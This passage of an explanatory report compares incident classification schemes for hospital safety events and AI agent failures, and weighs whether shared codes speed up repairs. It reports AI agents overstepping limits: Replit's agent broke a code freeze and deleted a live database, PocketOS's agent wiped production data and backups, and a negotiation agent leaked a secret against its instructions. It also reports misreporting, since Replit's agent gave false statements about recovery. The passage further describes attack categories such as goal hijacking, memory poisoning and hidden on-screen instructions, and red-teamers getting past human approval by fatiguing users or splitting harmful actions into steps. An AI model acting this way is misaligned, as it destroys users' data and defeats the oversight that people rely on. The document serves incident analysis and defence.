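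After some revision, the chosen set could classify 38% of the safety reports and still all of the tickets. The main reason for the gap was that the safety reports often didn't give the cause. Clinicians described what had gone wrong, but they may have had no means of knowing why. Help-desk staff had added notes to the tickets about the cause and the solution.

The researchers then applied the final categories to a new batch of 310 safety reports and 323 tickets, running to July 2019. Incorrect configuration accounted for 63% of the events from tickets but only 8% of those from safety reports. Usability problems, such as a confusing screen, made up 37% of the events from reports and 20% of those from tickets. Managers who read only one source would therefore have reached different conclusions about whether the software was hard to use or badly set up, depending on which source they read.

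Some of this difference probably arises because different staff report different problems. The researchers had the impression that many tickets concerned functions that pharmacy staff use, while bedside nurses, who handle a medicine last, often catch mistakes that others have made. The two systems may therefore have held different events, not just different descriptions of the same ones. The study doesn't report how many events appeared in both, which would be the most useful figure for studying how one failure comes to have several names.

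Two reviewers classified the new batch separately, after practising on a quarter of it and discussing their disagreements. On the remainder, they agreed on 87.8% of the safety reports (kappa 0.69) and 73.6% of the tickets (kappa 0.56), although the tickets contained more information about causes.

The most common dispute, over 29 of 212 tickets, was whether the software was set up incorrectly or had a faulty design. Suppose it rounds a newborn's dose to the nearest tenth of a millilitre when it should round to the nearest hundredth. That is a setup error if the designers specified hundredths and a design error if they specified tenths. The tickets often didn't record what the designers had intended, so the reviewers had to guess, and more practice wouldn't have changed that.

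Anyone investigating the retailer's deletion would face the same question about the engineer's account. Somebody may have decided the agent needed those rights, or forgotten to replace a temporary login. The company could prevent this argument by writing down, before an agent starts work, which rights it is meant to have.

People can combine two sets of records without shared categories. *Computer‐based simulation to reduce EHR‐related chemotherapy ordering errors* describes a children's cancer unit whose staff reviewed help-desk and safety reports and talked to IT specialists. They listed ten weaknesses in the software, then concentrated on those that had contributed to repeated events or would probably affect many staff. Within a single unit, people who know the work can apparently find recurring problems by reading reports and talking to colleagues.

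That is much harder with agents, because the records sit in different companies. Mayo Clinic could open both of its systems, but when an agent fails, the model's developer, the maker of the surrounding software and the customer may each hold some of the records and have legal or commercial reasons to keep them private. The same model may also be used by thousands of other customers, so the most useful earlier case could easily be in another customer's files. Agents are easier to investigate than hospitals in one respect, because software can log every command an agent issues, whereas a nurse has to remember what happened on a busy shift.

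### What became of the common schemes

Sherman and colleagues were unsure from the start whether hospitals would adopt the WHO scheme, because changing an existing reporting system can be expensive. WHO's web page for the resulting framework, *The conceptual framework for the international classification for patient safety* (2009), now describes it as an information model for understanding incidents and states that it "is not a classification."

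WHO later produced a simpler tool, the Minimal Information Model. The *Minimal Information Model User Guide* explains that reporting systems struggled to extract practical information from the vast amount of data they collected, and that many countries had not begun collecting reports nationally. Ideas from the larger framework remain in the latest revision of the International Classification of Diseases, which lets coders combine several codes to describe one case of harm.

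The agreed definitions spread unevenly. In *An international perspective on definitions and terminology* (2020), Hegarty, Flaherty and colleagues reviewed 50 publications on how countries report serious incidents. They found that the WHO framework was a key reference, particularly in Europe, but that health services often amended it. Canada's definition of a "patient safety incident" is almost word for word WHO's, but Scotland's definition of an "adverse event" includes near misses, while WHO's requires harm. Scottish adverse events are therefore not directly comparable with those of a country that follows WHO's definition.

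*NQF endorses Patient Safety Event Taxonomy* predicted in 2005 that safety professionals in the United States would all be speaking the same language "before long". The National Quality Forum (NQF), a standards body, had endorsed the Joint Commission's taxonomy, and Kenneth Kizer, who led the forum, expected the federal government to use it too. Existing systems would map their categories to the taxonomy at first and gradually adopt it.

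The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) later developed its own standard forms, the Common Formats. Hospitals can send reports to patient safety organisations, which can pass them to a national database if the reports are in these formats. *Patient Safety Organizations*, a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that 31 of the 74 organisations could not contribute in 2019 because they didn't use the formats. The formats made the national data easier to combine, but they also excluded two-fifths of the possible contributors.

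The database has grown since then, and AHRQ's *NPSD Dashboards* cover more than 3.7 million records submitted through 2025, in two versions of the formats. But the HHS inspector general's 2025 report, *The Patient Safety Organization Program*, concluded that the programme had fallen short of its national aims. It found that definitions of patient harm still "vary widely", which makes it hard to combine events and analyse trends. Some hospitals were also reluctant to share data because they were unsure whether the law would keep it confidential.

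Definitions also affect whether staff record an event at all, and a classification can only group events that were recorded. Another inspector general report, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, named inconsistent definitions of harm as a root problem, according to the trade publication OR Manager (2025).

England had a national system for two decades' worth of habits to form around, and then replaced it.

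The National Reporting and Learning System closed on June 30, 2024, and its successor, Learn from Patient Safety Events, received 804,069 incident reports in the first three months of 2026. At that rate, the new system would collect as many records in about 14 months as the American database held by the end of 2025.

The new system collects less information about the type of incident than the old one did. One question covers the "agents" involved, meaning things like medicines, devices and software, and most answers are "none of the above". NHS England expected this, because the question is mainly for sending records to the right organisations and triggering further questions. Even so, that answer would be little help to someone looking for a recurring failure.

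The categories also keep changing. In early 2026, hospital trusts and primary care recorded about 18% of their incidents under version 6 of the classification and the rest under version 5, and 75 organisations were using both. To compare where incidents had happened, the analysts had to merge some of the narrower categories. An older system, StEIS, is staying in use until the new one can take over its functions, according to NHS England's *Overview of patient safety event recording systems*.

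Because of the change of system, England published no official statistics on these incidents between October 2022 and April 2025, and there is no direct link between the old data and the new. NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* (2026) compares monthly averages from before and after the switch. Total reports rose by about 13%, but reports of moderate harm rose by 89% and reports of deaths by 128%, from 558 a month to 1,273.

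NHS England thinks it unlikely that care had become so much more dangerous. The new system defines levels of harm more clearly, but it also receives reports live, without the checks on harm that used to come before a manual upload. Some staff were also new to the system. An archive of agent incidents that changed its severity scale or reporting software could show a similar jump, and readers might blame the latest models.

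Live reporting made the records arrive sooner. The median delay between an incident and its appearance in the national system was 20 days in the year to March 2022 and zero by early 2026. NHS England attributes this to the end of manual uploads, so the improvement came from connecting hospitals' software to the national system rather than from agreeing on names for the incidents.

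## Which shared codes exist for agent failures, and do they fit together?

People who study AI agents can choose from at least ten classification schemes, four of them less than a year old, whereas hospitals struggled to adopt even one common scheme. The AI schemes conflict less than their number suggests, because many of them classify different things. In the furniture retailer's case, four schemes could separately label the attack, the failure mode, the harm and the event itself without contradicting one another. Schemes conflict when they classify the same kind of thing but divide it into different categories.

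### Attacks and security risks

OWASP, whose list of language-model risks Ravia compared with EchoLeak, published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications on December 9, 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, credit hundreds of contributors and a review board with members from NIST, Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute. They name an example for six of the ten categories but describe each category only briefly. Kumar and colleagues needed firmer boundaries when they coded their Agent Incident Registry, so they wrote a rule for each one. The table condenses those rules. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect models to outside tools.)

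| Code | Name | What puts a case in the category | OWASP's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker's text redirects the agent's aim, decisions or actions | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely, within the rights it has | Amazon Q, a coding assistant |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | Someone or something abuses credentials, delegated authority or inherited rights | None named |
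| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A plugin, package, model or other component is hostile or compromised | An attack through GitHub's MCP connection |
| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | Code runs where it should not have been able to | AutoGPT, an early agent |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | Corrupted stored material affects what the agent does later | An attack on Gemini's memory |
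| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges, alters or intercepts a message between agents | None named |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | A fault spreads beyond the place where it began | None named |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person relies on wrong or deceptive output and takes the harmful step | None named |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | An agent acts harmfully or deceptively outside its function or authority | The Replit deletion |

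The ten categories cover different kinds of things. ASI01 is mostly a technique, ASI08 is a way for problems to spread, and ASI09 includes a person's mistake. The retailer's deletion would fit at least three of them, because the customer's note redirected the agent (ASI01), the agent deleted live records with a legitimate tool (ASI02), and it used rights inherited from an engineer (ASI03). Those three codes match the machine-learning, product and security tickets fairly well, but none matches the compliance ticket, because that ticket records a harm, the loss of personal data.

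Prompt injection, probably the most familiar name for an agent failure, tops OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications but is not a category in its agentic list. OWASP maps it to six of the agentic list's ten categories, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. The agentic list also has no category called "excessive agency", which the security company ReversingLabs reports rose from sixth to third in the LLM list's 2026 edition. Two colleagues who both cite "the OWASP Top 10" may therefore have different categories in mind.

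MITRE's ATLAS classifies the techniques attackers use against AI systems, much as ATT&CK does for ordinary networks. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) counts 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques under 15 tactics, and 33 case studies. Each technique has a "maturity" label that describes the evidence behind it. "Feasible", for example, means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. ATLAS has been growing quickly. One project that MITRE (2026) describes contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, many of them for agents.

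MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw and used these techniques to break attacks into steps and look for "chokepoints" that attackers rely on. Blocking such a step could stop several kinds of attack at once. This is a good reason to classify by technique, but it applies only to failures that involve an attacker.

### Ways of going wrong

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, published a taxonomy of agent failure modes in April 2025. It was largely a forecast, based on interviews, the team's early experience, and exercises in which several companies worked out what might go wrong. A second version followed in June 2026, after 12 months of tests on agents in use. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* reports that the tests confirmed some of the forecasts and falsified others, without listing which. The update adds seven categories:

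- **Supply chain compromise:** a plugin or tool description contains hostile instructions in plain language, so there is no malicious program for a scanner to find.
- **Goal hijacking:** instructions that look like part of the job quietly change the agent's final goal.
- **Inter-agent trust escalation:** a compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and the agent in charge does not check.
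- **Visual attacks:** an agent that operates a screen reads instructions that people can't see, such as tiny text.
- **Session contamination:** material introduced early in a long session biases later steps, none of which looks suspicious alone.
- **MCP and plugin abuse:** an attacker exploits the way agents connect to tools, for example by making one server override another.
- **Capability disclosure:** an agent reveals its tools, or what triggers a request for human approval.

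Some of these describe technology that was barely in use a year earlier. OpenClaw appeared only in January 2026, and agents that operate screens had mostly been research projects. Goal hijacking corrects a flaw in the first version, which did not clearly separate how an attacker takes control of an agent from what the attacker wants it to do.

The failure Microsoft's testers exploited most consistently was in human approval, which they got around by wearing people down with requests or by splitting a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. The first version already included this failure, so at least one forecast was good. But testers who play attackers mostly find out what attackers can do. The new categories all concern attacks or information that would help an attacker, so none of them fits an agent that deletes a database by itself.

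OWASP and Microsoft now both have a category for hijacked goals, but they cover different cases. Under Kumar and colleagues' rule, OWASP's category includes any attacker's text that redirects an agent. Microsoft's is narrower, and its taxonomy has a separate category for prompt injection through outside content. OWASP gives EchoLeak as an example of a hijacked goal, but an analyst using Microsoft's taxonomy might well file it under injection. A crosswalk that matched the two categories by name would misclassify EchoLeak.

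Researchers built MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, from records of agents at work. They studied seven popular multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks and found 14 failure modes, which fall under three headings: poor specifications, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Agreement between coders reached a kappa of 0.88, well above the roughly 0.7 in the ATT&CK studies. However, the researchers developed the categories through repeated agreement tests, so newcomers who had only the definitions might agree less often.

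Shared codes can also stop fitting when agents work for different people. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied such cases, including a buyer's agent negotiating with a seller's. They derived 20 failure modes from more than 2,500 runs and matched each one to its nearest equivalent in MAST:

| Relation to MAST | Failure modes |
|---|---|
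| The same failure occurs in both settings | 5 |
| MAST has a milder version | 6 |
| The failure changes meaning | 2 |
| MAST has no equivalent | 7 |

One of the matches that change meaning pairs nearly opposite behaviors. In MAST, "information withholding" is a failure because an agent that keeps facts from its teammates harms the team. Its nearest equivalent in the newer taxonomy is an agent revealing its own side's secrets. In one run, a seller's agent told the buyer's agent that the seller would accept $350,000, although its instructions prohibited this. Someone who used the crosswalk to look for leaks would find cases where agents had withheld information.

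Other matches lose detail. Shekkizhar and colleagues distinguish an agent that never checks another agent's claim from one that accepts outside evidence without examining the source. Both correspond to MAST's "no or incomplete verification", so translating cases into MAST and back would erase the distinction. Shekkizhar and colleagues call the mapping "many-to-one and approximate".

### Breakdowns between people and agents

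*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, published in November 2026, classifies what happened between an agent and the people who used or encountered it. Its 12 failure modes fall into three stages: during the interaction, once something has gone wrong, and over time. For example, in "no timely intervention", a user could see the failure but had no chance to stop it, so a pause before risky actions would help. In "intervention or handoff failure", somebody tried to stop the agent and couldn't, so a working stop button would help. The researchers separated the two during more than 16 rounds of revision because the users' options differed.

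Two of the researchers independently coded 139 incidents and reached kappas between 0.74 and 0.93, depending on the failure mode. As with MAST, the coders had helped write the categories.

The study also gives direct evidence that agent failures are hard to find by name. The researchers began with 3,754 records from the AI Incident Database and a similar archive, AIAAIC. Many titles don't mention an agent, so the researchers searched for the names of 98 products, an "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot". They then checked a random 280 of the records the searches hadn't matched and found that 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the searches missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of the relevant ones. The study counts some chatbots as agents, so a narrower definition could change that share.

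### Events and harms

The AI Incident Database, which assigns each event a number, and AIAAIC, which collects incidents and controversies by hand, seem to overlap little. In a sample of 30 incidents with "agent" in the title, only six appeared in both.

The OECD's monitor gathers news automatically and labels each event by harm, severity and the groups affected. MIT's incident tracker takes its records from the AI Incident Database and adds two sets of codes, one for the area of risk and one for the cause, including whether a person or an AI system was responsible and whether the result was intentional.

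These archives cover much more than agents, from faulty image labels to runaway robots, which limits what their forms can require. Kumar and colleagues found that none consistently required the facts someone investigating an agent failure would want, such as the agent's role, its degree of autonomy, its tools, what triggered the failure, and whether a safeguard worked.

### The Agent Incident Registry

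Kumar and colleagues built their registry to record those facts. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. They looked for candidates that might describe the same event, using shared identifiers, sources and quotations, matching companies and dates, and similar titles. A curator reviewed every proposed match. Merging removed 115 duplicates, almost one candidate in five, and left 487 records.

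Each record must have a source that the team retrieved and a quotation that supports it. The team left another 52 leads out of the statistics because they lacked such a source. Each event counts once, however many people it affected, so a campaign with thousands of victims has the same weight as one lost folder.

Every record has a permanent number, such as AIR-2025-0061 for the Replit deletion. The team never reuses a number, and if it merges two records, the old number still leads to the merged record. The categories are in separate fields, so the team can revise why it thinks an event happened without renumbering the record. Kumar and colleagues took this arrangement from CVE and CWE.

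The registry also separates realised harm, in which a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability, in which somebody showed that harm was possible. A further field records how the event became public:

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone observed an attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| An agent failed without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
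| Someone disclosed a vulnerability responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers demonstrated an attack | 86 | 3 |

Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve realised harm, but that figure depends mostly on who publishes. Twice as many disclosures and demonstrations with the same results would have lowered the share to 24% without making anyone safer. A list that mixed realised harm with disclosures and demonstrations could therefore make agents look more or less dangerous depending on how much security researchers had published.

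The registry's labels are less dependable than its numbers. One curator assigned or settled the initial labels, and a second person checked all 487 records but could see the existing labels. This kind of check can catch mistakes, but it can't measure how often two people would independently choose the same label, so the registry has no kappa to compare with MAST's.

The sources are public disclosures that the team found through English-language searches, and one research website supplied the largest group. Excluding that website raises the share of realised harm from 24% to 31% among generative systems in which the agent itself acted. The records would also give little help to a team deciding which safeguard to buy, because the sources for 390 of the 487 records don't establish whether a safeguard worked, and the field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in every record.

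Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, which gives it some incentive to favor a long list of dangers. The rule about quotations limits how much this could affect the registry. The researchers planned a correction process independent of the employer, but it was not yet operating when they froze the data in September 2026.

### What 964 codes mean

Kumar and colleagues also coded the records using OWASP's agentic list. They judged 36 records outside its scope, mostly failures of perception or planning in systems that don't use generative AI. The other 451 records received 964 codes, an average of 2.14 each. Of those 451 records, 350 had more than one code and 101 had one.

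Giving a record several codes makes it easier to find, as in the WHO scheme, but the average of 2.14 codes does not show that a typical incident had two separate causes. A record may have two codes because two different things went wrong, as at the retailer, or because the categories overlap and a single fact satisfies both rules. The team also generally kept the codes its curator had already chosen and added any others that its written rules supported, which tends to raise the average. For 175 records, all the codes came from the rules.

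Counting how often codes occur together would help show whether each one adds information. If nearly every record with ASI01 also had ASI02, the second code would add little. Having two people code the same records independently could show whether the coding rules are clear. Neither check would show how common each risk is, because the registry is not a random sample of agent failures.

Every record within OWASP's scope received a code, but this is also not very impressive, because categories as broad as "tool misuse" and "rogue agents" can cover most harmful things an agent might do.

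The number of codes an incident gets can depend on who codes it. In October 2025, OWASP's incident tracker, *ASI Agentic Exploits & Incidents*, gave EchoLeak a single code from an older OWASP list, T06, for goal manipulation. A later version gives it ASI01, ASI02 and ASI06, although the description of the attack is the same.

### Coding the Replit deletion

The Replit deletion is a useful test because no attacker was involved, and the agent broke a code freeze and then gave false information.

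Under OWASP's list, with Kumar and colleagues' rules, the Replit incident is coded as ASI02 and ASI10, and possibly ASI03. ASI02 applies because the agent used ordinary database commands that its access allowed. ASI10 applies because the agent acted outside its authority and then made false reports. Sotiropoulos and colleagues also use Replit as their example of ASI10, which they associate with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". ASI03 is debatable because nobody stole credentials, but a strict coder might say that the agent abused the authority Lemkin had delegated to it. ASI01 does not apply because no attacker's text redirected the agent. ASI09 does not apply either, despite the false claim about restoring the data, because its rule requires a person to take the harmful step.

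ATLAS has no code for one of the best-known agent failures of 2025, because ATLAS classifies attackers' techniques and no attacker was involved. A security team that tracked agent failures only by ATLAS technique would be unable to classify this one.

The AI Incident Database displays machine-assigned MIT codes for the event. They give the area of risk as "lack of capability or robustness", the cause as AI, and the result as unintentional. These codes conflict with OWASP's, since both schemes describe why the agent failed. OWASP's "concealment" suggests that the agent hid what it had done, while MIT's "lack of capability" suggests that it couldn't do better. Lemkin was unsure why the agent had given him a false answer, so there is no firm evidence for either code.

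The OECD entry lists economic or property damage and harm to reputation, with a business as the victim. It describes the system's tasks as "content generation" and "interaction support/chatbots". These codes don't show that the system could change a database, and a chatbot that published false claims about a company could easily receive the same codes.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* uses Replit as an example of "insufficient control", because Lemkin had set a freeze and the agent ignored it. "Boundary violation" would also fit, since the agent did something that the user had not delegated. The taxonomy allows both labels. MAST is for groups of agents, so it doesn't strictly apply, but its failure mode "disobey task specification" would describe the ignored freeze quite well.

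Names in quotation marks in the table below are published codes for this event, and names in italics follow from applying the definitions.

| Scheme | Code for the Replit deletion | What the code leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP agentic list | "Rogue Agents"; *Tool Misuse and Exploitation* | Whether anyone suffered harm |
| MITRE ATLAS | *None* | The whole event |
| MIT codes | "Lack of capability or robustness"; "unintentional" | The freeze and the agent's access |
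| OECD monitor | "Economic/Property"; "Reputational" | How it happened |
| Human-agent taxonomy | "Insufficient control"; *boundary violation* | The type of damage |
| Agent Incident Registry | "Semi-autonomous"; *failure without an attacker; realised harm* | Whether the agent's false statements were deliberate |

Most of these codes fit together. An investigator could combine them into a reasonable description, such as that an agent with partial autonomy ignored a limit, misused a legitimate tool and caused economic damage to a business. The schemes overlap on the agent exceeding its authority, but they differ on whether it was deceptive or incapable.

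### Would the codes find the next deletion?

Codes are more useful here if they lead from one case to similar ones. The AI Incident Database's editors manually linked the Replit incident to one from the same month, in which Google's coding agent Gemini CLI misinterpreted a series of commands and deleted a user's files. The database's automatic text comparison did much worse. Its suggestions for the Replit incident included an image program's racist labels, a security robot that fell into a fountain, and a chess channel that YouTube had banned by mistake.

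In October 2025, OWASP's tracker listed the Replit case under T07, "Deceptive Behaviour", and the Gemini CLI case under T11, "Unexpected RCE" (remote code execution, running commands on someone else's computer). Each code describes something that the other case lacked or that the person classifying it considered less important. But both users lost live data to a coding agent, and someone who searched for either code would have missed the other case.

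In April 2026, another coding agent deleted the production database and all backups of PocketOS, which provides software for rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* uses PocketOS to illustrate "no timely intervention", a different failure mode from Replit's. The difference may only reflect the choice of examples, since an incident can have several modes in that taxonomy.

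The agent at PocketOS used an access token that was issued for managing web domains but could also destroy production data. Under Kumar and colleagues' rules, that case would probably receive ASI02 and ASI03. The Replit case would share ASI02, so a search for that code would find both, along with every other misuse of a legitimate tool. The analyst would still have to read the records to pick out the deletions.

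Help Net Security reports that OWASP has since treated the Replit incident as a failure of permissions, in the 2026 edition of its review of agent security. An attacker could use prompt injection to exploit the same access that let the agent delete data by mistake, so OWASP argues that safety and security teams should no longer work separately. Within about a year, OWASP had described the same event as deception, as a rogue agent, and as a permissions problem. The last description is the most useful to an engineer because it identifies something that both Replit and PocketOS could change.

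Several crosswalks now connect the schemes. OWASP maps its language-model list to its agentic list, CWE, ATLAS and NIST's work. The public site of Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* uses another taxonomy, with seven domains and 17 categories, and maps it to OWASP, ATLAS, NIST's framework, the EU AI Act and some industry standards. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, an online index, maps each of its entries to four schemes. These crosswalks mostly link security lists to one another and to compliance frameworks. None of the three includes MIT's codes, the OECD's types of harm or the failure modes from the human-agent study. The crosswalks would probably help the retailer's security and compliance teams more than its product team.

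### Numbers for failures that are not vulnerabilities

CVE numbers identify vulnerabilities, so the Replit deletion, which was an event, could not have one. It does have at least two other identifiers: Incident 1152 in the AI Incident Database and AIR-2025-0061 in Enkrypt AI's Agent Incident Registry, which the company describes as "CVE for agent incidents". Organisations therefore already issue identifiers for agent failures that involve no attacker.

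The registry is comparable to CVE in its design, but not yet as an institution. Unlike CVE, it belongs to a single company, Enkrypt AI, which reserves all rights and asks people to contact it before reusing the data, though it has promised an open licence. Rival security companies might hesitate to use Enkrypt AI's numbers in their own products.

The numbering schemes also differ in how many incidents they list. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* has more than 7,000 entries, compared with the registry's 487. The totals aren't directly comparable because the larger one covers generative AI as well as agents, so quoting either as "the number of AI security incidents" means adopting that source's definition.

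All these numbers identify events, and a failure that recurs in different products has no number of its own. The closest thing is the AI Incident Database's "variant", a new event with the same causes, harms and AI system as an earlier one. The editors group variants under the first event's number, even if the press never reported them. A second deletion by Replit's agent might qualify. The Gemini CLI case involved a different system, so it has its own number, 1178, and an editor's note links it to the Replit case.

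## Do shared codes speed up repairs?

PocketOS lost its database in April 2026, four months after OWASP had published a category that included the similar deletion at Replit. The category could have helped only if somebody had noticed that PocketOS ran the same risk, had the authority to change the set-up, and then replaced the access token that could destroy live data. Several steps lie between a label and a repair:

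| Step | How a shared code could help | What else the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody matches reports of the same thing | An identifier links reports that use different words | Somebody has to issue the number and let others see it |
| Somebody sees a pattern across different cases | A category collects similar cases | The category has to be narrow enough, and people have to apply it alike |
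| Somebody becomes responsible | A record that names a product points to its maker | An order, a contract or public embarrassment |
| A repair exists | A category can lead to an earlier repair that somebody can copy | Somebody has to design and test it |
| Users install the repair | Software can search for systems that still have the flaw | Staff, time and willingness to interrupt a working system |

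Codes help most directly with matching and seeing patterns, so their value depends on how much of the delay occurs at those steps. At General Motors, investigators took most of a decade to connect the stalls, the switch and the air bags, and better codes might have saved years. With ordinary software flaws, the long delay often comes after somebody has recognised the flaw and written a repair, because most users have yet to install it.

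### The list of exploited flaws

The largest body of evidence on repair times concerns the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, which the US agency CISA started in November 2021. In *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley explain that CISA lists a flaw only if it has a CVE number, there is credible evidence that attackers are using it, and users have a patch or some other way to protect themselves.

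According to CISA's own data, listed flaws were fixed an average of nine days faster than others, and 36 days faster if they were exposed to the internet. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) reports a much larger gap, based on external internet scans by the security vendor Bitsight that could detect about a fifth of the listed flaws. Half of the listed flaws detected were gone after 174 days, compared with 621 days for unlisted ones.

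A common list may work, and these figures are sometimes taken as proof that it does, but they can't show what a CVE number contributes, because the unlisted flaws in Bitsight's data have CVE numbers too. The listed flaws differ in that they are known to have been exploited, US federal agencies have a deadline to fix them, and they are more often critical (nearly 60% of the listed flaws in the sample, against 30% of the others). They also all had a remedy, which may not be true of the rest.

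Some of Edwards's narrower comparisons help to separate these influences:

| Comparison | Main difference between the groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Listed and unlisted flaws of critical severity | Exploitation and deadline | Listed flaws fixed 2.6 times faster |
| Listed and unlisted flaws of medium severity | Exploitation and deadline | Almost no difference |
| Listed flaws with and without known use in ransomware | Kind of exploitation | Ransomware flaws fixed 2.5 times faster |
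| Federal agencies and other organisations, listed flaws only | Whether the deadline is binding | Agencies fixed 63% more by the deadline |
| Flaws with and without a CVE number | The code | Not measured |

Surprisingly, being on the list did not also speed up medium-severity repairs, as it should have if listing alone were enough to make people act. Security teams probably sort their work by severity first and look at the list afterwards.

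The deadline seems to have sped up repairs. Of the critical flaws with a one-week deadline, federal agencies fixed 53.6% on time, while everyone else fixed 34.2%. Agencies differ from companies in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole gap. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the directive that made the deadlines binding, also told agencies to assign roles and responsibilities for the repairs, which a code alone cannot do. Agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for being late, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

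State and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure had no such duty. Among those enrolled in CISA's scanning service, the share of listed flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more still fell by 31%, compared with 72% at federal agencies. The list may therefore help organizations that are not required to act on it, although regular scan results could have had the same effect.

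CVE numbers made this possible, because an order to fix a particular flaw within two weeks needs a name that thousands of administrators will understand the same way. Goldstein and colleagues write that a newly discovered flaw may not have a number yet, which "could slow down any defensive action", so CISA's staff work with vendors to get one. This is probably the strongest argument that identifiers speed up repairs, but it comes from people who run such a programme, and nobody has estimated how many days identifiers save.

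In June 2026, CISA changed its approach with a new directive that requires agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer the others (CISA, 2026). FedRAMP (2026), the US government's programme for approving cloud services, lists the four criteria: whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is on the KEV list, whether an attack can be automated, and how much damage an attack could do.

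### Repairs that already exist

For most exploited flaws, a patch was published well before the official warning, so most users could have acted on the warning at once. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) compared the dates for 455 flaws. The first evidence of a patch came before the first evidence of exploitation for 307 of them, by a median of 188 days, and after it for 59. The order was unclear for the other 89. The exploitation date is mostly the day a catalog listed the flaw, so attackers may well have struck before the patch.

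Many security flaws go unfixed even when they have a number and a place on a government list such as KEV. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, cites a yearly review by Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells security services. The review found that organisations fully fixed 26% of KEV-listed vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to full resolution rose from 32 to 43 days. Qualys, a security vendor that contributed data, saw the number of cases to be fixed rise by 78%, while the median time for those that staff closed stayed at nine days. So staff worked about as fast as before on each flaw they got to, but they got to a smaller share of them.

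*CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for the most severe flaws. The average time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw had fallen to about 33 days by 2024, while the median time to remediation was 1,668 days (over four and a half years). That is far longer than either vendor's figure. However, the three sources count different flaws and measure from different starting points, so none of their figures should be quoted as "the" repair time.

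Repairs face another delay when software includes other people's code, because programmers who build on an open-source package have to adopt the repaired version before their own users are safe. *Dependency Practices for Vulnerability Mitigation* (2023) found that most packages have a fix within a day of a flaw's public disclosure, because their maintainers usually get a private warning first. Programmers who depend on the package tend to take much longer to adopt the fix, particularly when the flaw is less severe. *Lags in the Release, Adoption, and Propagation of npm Vulnerability Fixes* (2019) had already found that releasing a fix for a JavaScript package quickly does not ensure that others adopt it quickly.

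A shared code helps more when recognition takes up more of the total delay. Suppose people need two weeks to work out that several reports concern one flaw, and then take Bitsight's 174 days to repair it. A code that made recognition immediate would shorten the total by about 7%. If recognition took a year and the repair took a day, the same code would remove nearly all of the delay.

AI might also reduce the work of making repairs, which would leave recognition as a larger part of the delay. Sistany cites research systems that write plausible patches for more than 80% of the flaws in some tests. He doubts this will help enough, because writing the patch is often a small part of the work. Somebody still has to check that the patch breaks nothing, adapt it for older versions and persuade customers to upgrade. He concedes that he knows of no published breakdown of the effort involved, so his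 doubt rests on argument rather than measurement.

### Flaws without a CVE number

Researchers would have to compare numbered flaws with similar unnumbered ones to find out whether a number speeds up repairs. Unnumbered flaws are common. Maintainers of open-source software often repair a flaw without announcing it, which is called a silent fix. *Silent Vulnerable Dependency Alert Prediction with Vulnerability Key Aspect Explanation* (2023) cites earlier research which found that more than half of open-source flaws were missing from the main public databases or were added very late. Publication in NIST's database lagged by 77 days on average.

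A missing record can keep developers from installing a repair, because many programs that warn them about dangerous packages look up each package in a public database. If the flaw isn't listed there, no warning appears, and the repaired version looks like a routine update. A developer who updates only for security reasons may then stay exposed for years, though one who updates everything automatically will get the repair anyway.

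That makes it plausible that a number speeds up installation, but this is hard to test. Flaws that get numbers are probably more serious on average and occur in more popular software, so people would fix them sooner anyway. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) comes close to the right design. It tracks fixes to Java packages through their release, the flaw's entry in NIST's database, and adoption by other projects, and it distinguishes silent fixes from publicly discussed ones. But all the flaws it follows have CVE records, so it cannot show what happens to flaws that never get one.

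An experiment would be fairly easy. Researchers could warn the owners of vulnerable systems about the same flaw in the same words, and include the CVE number in only half of the messages.

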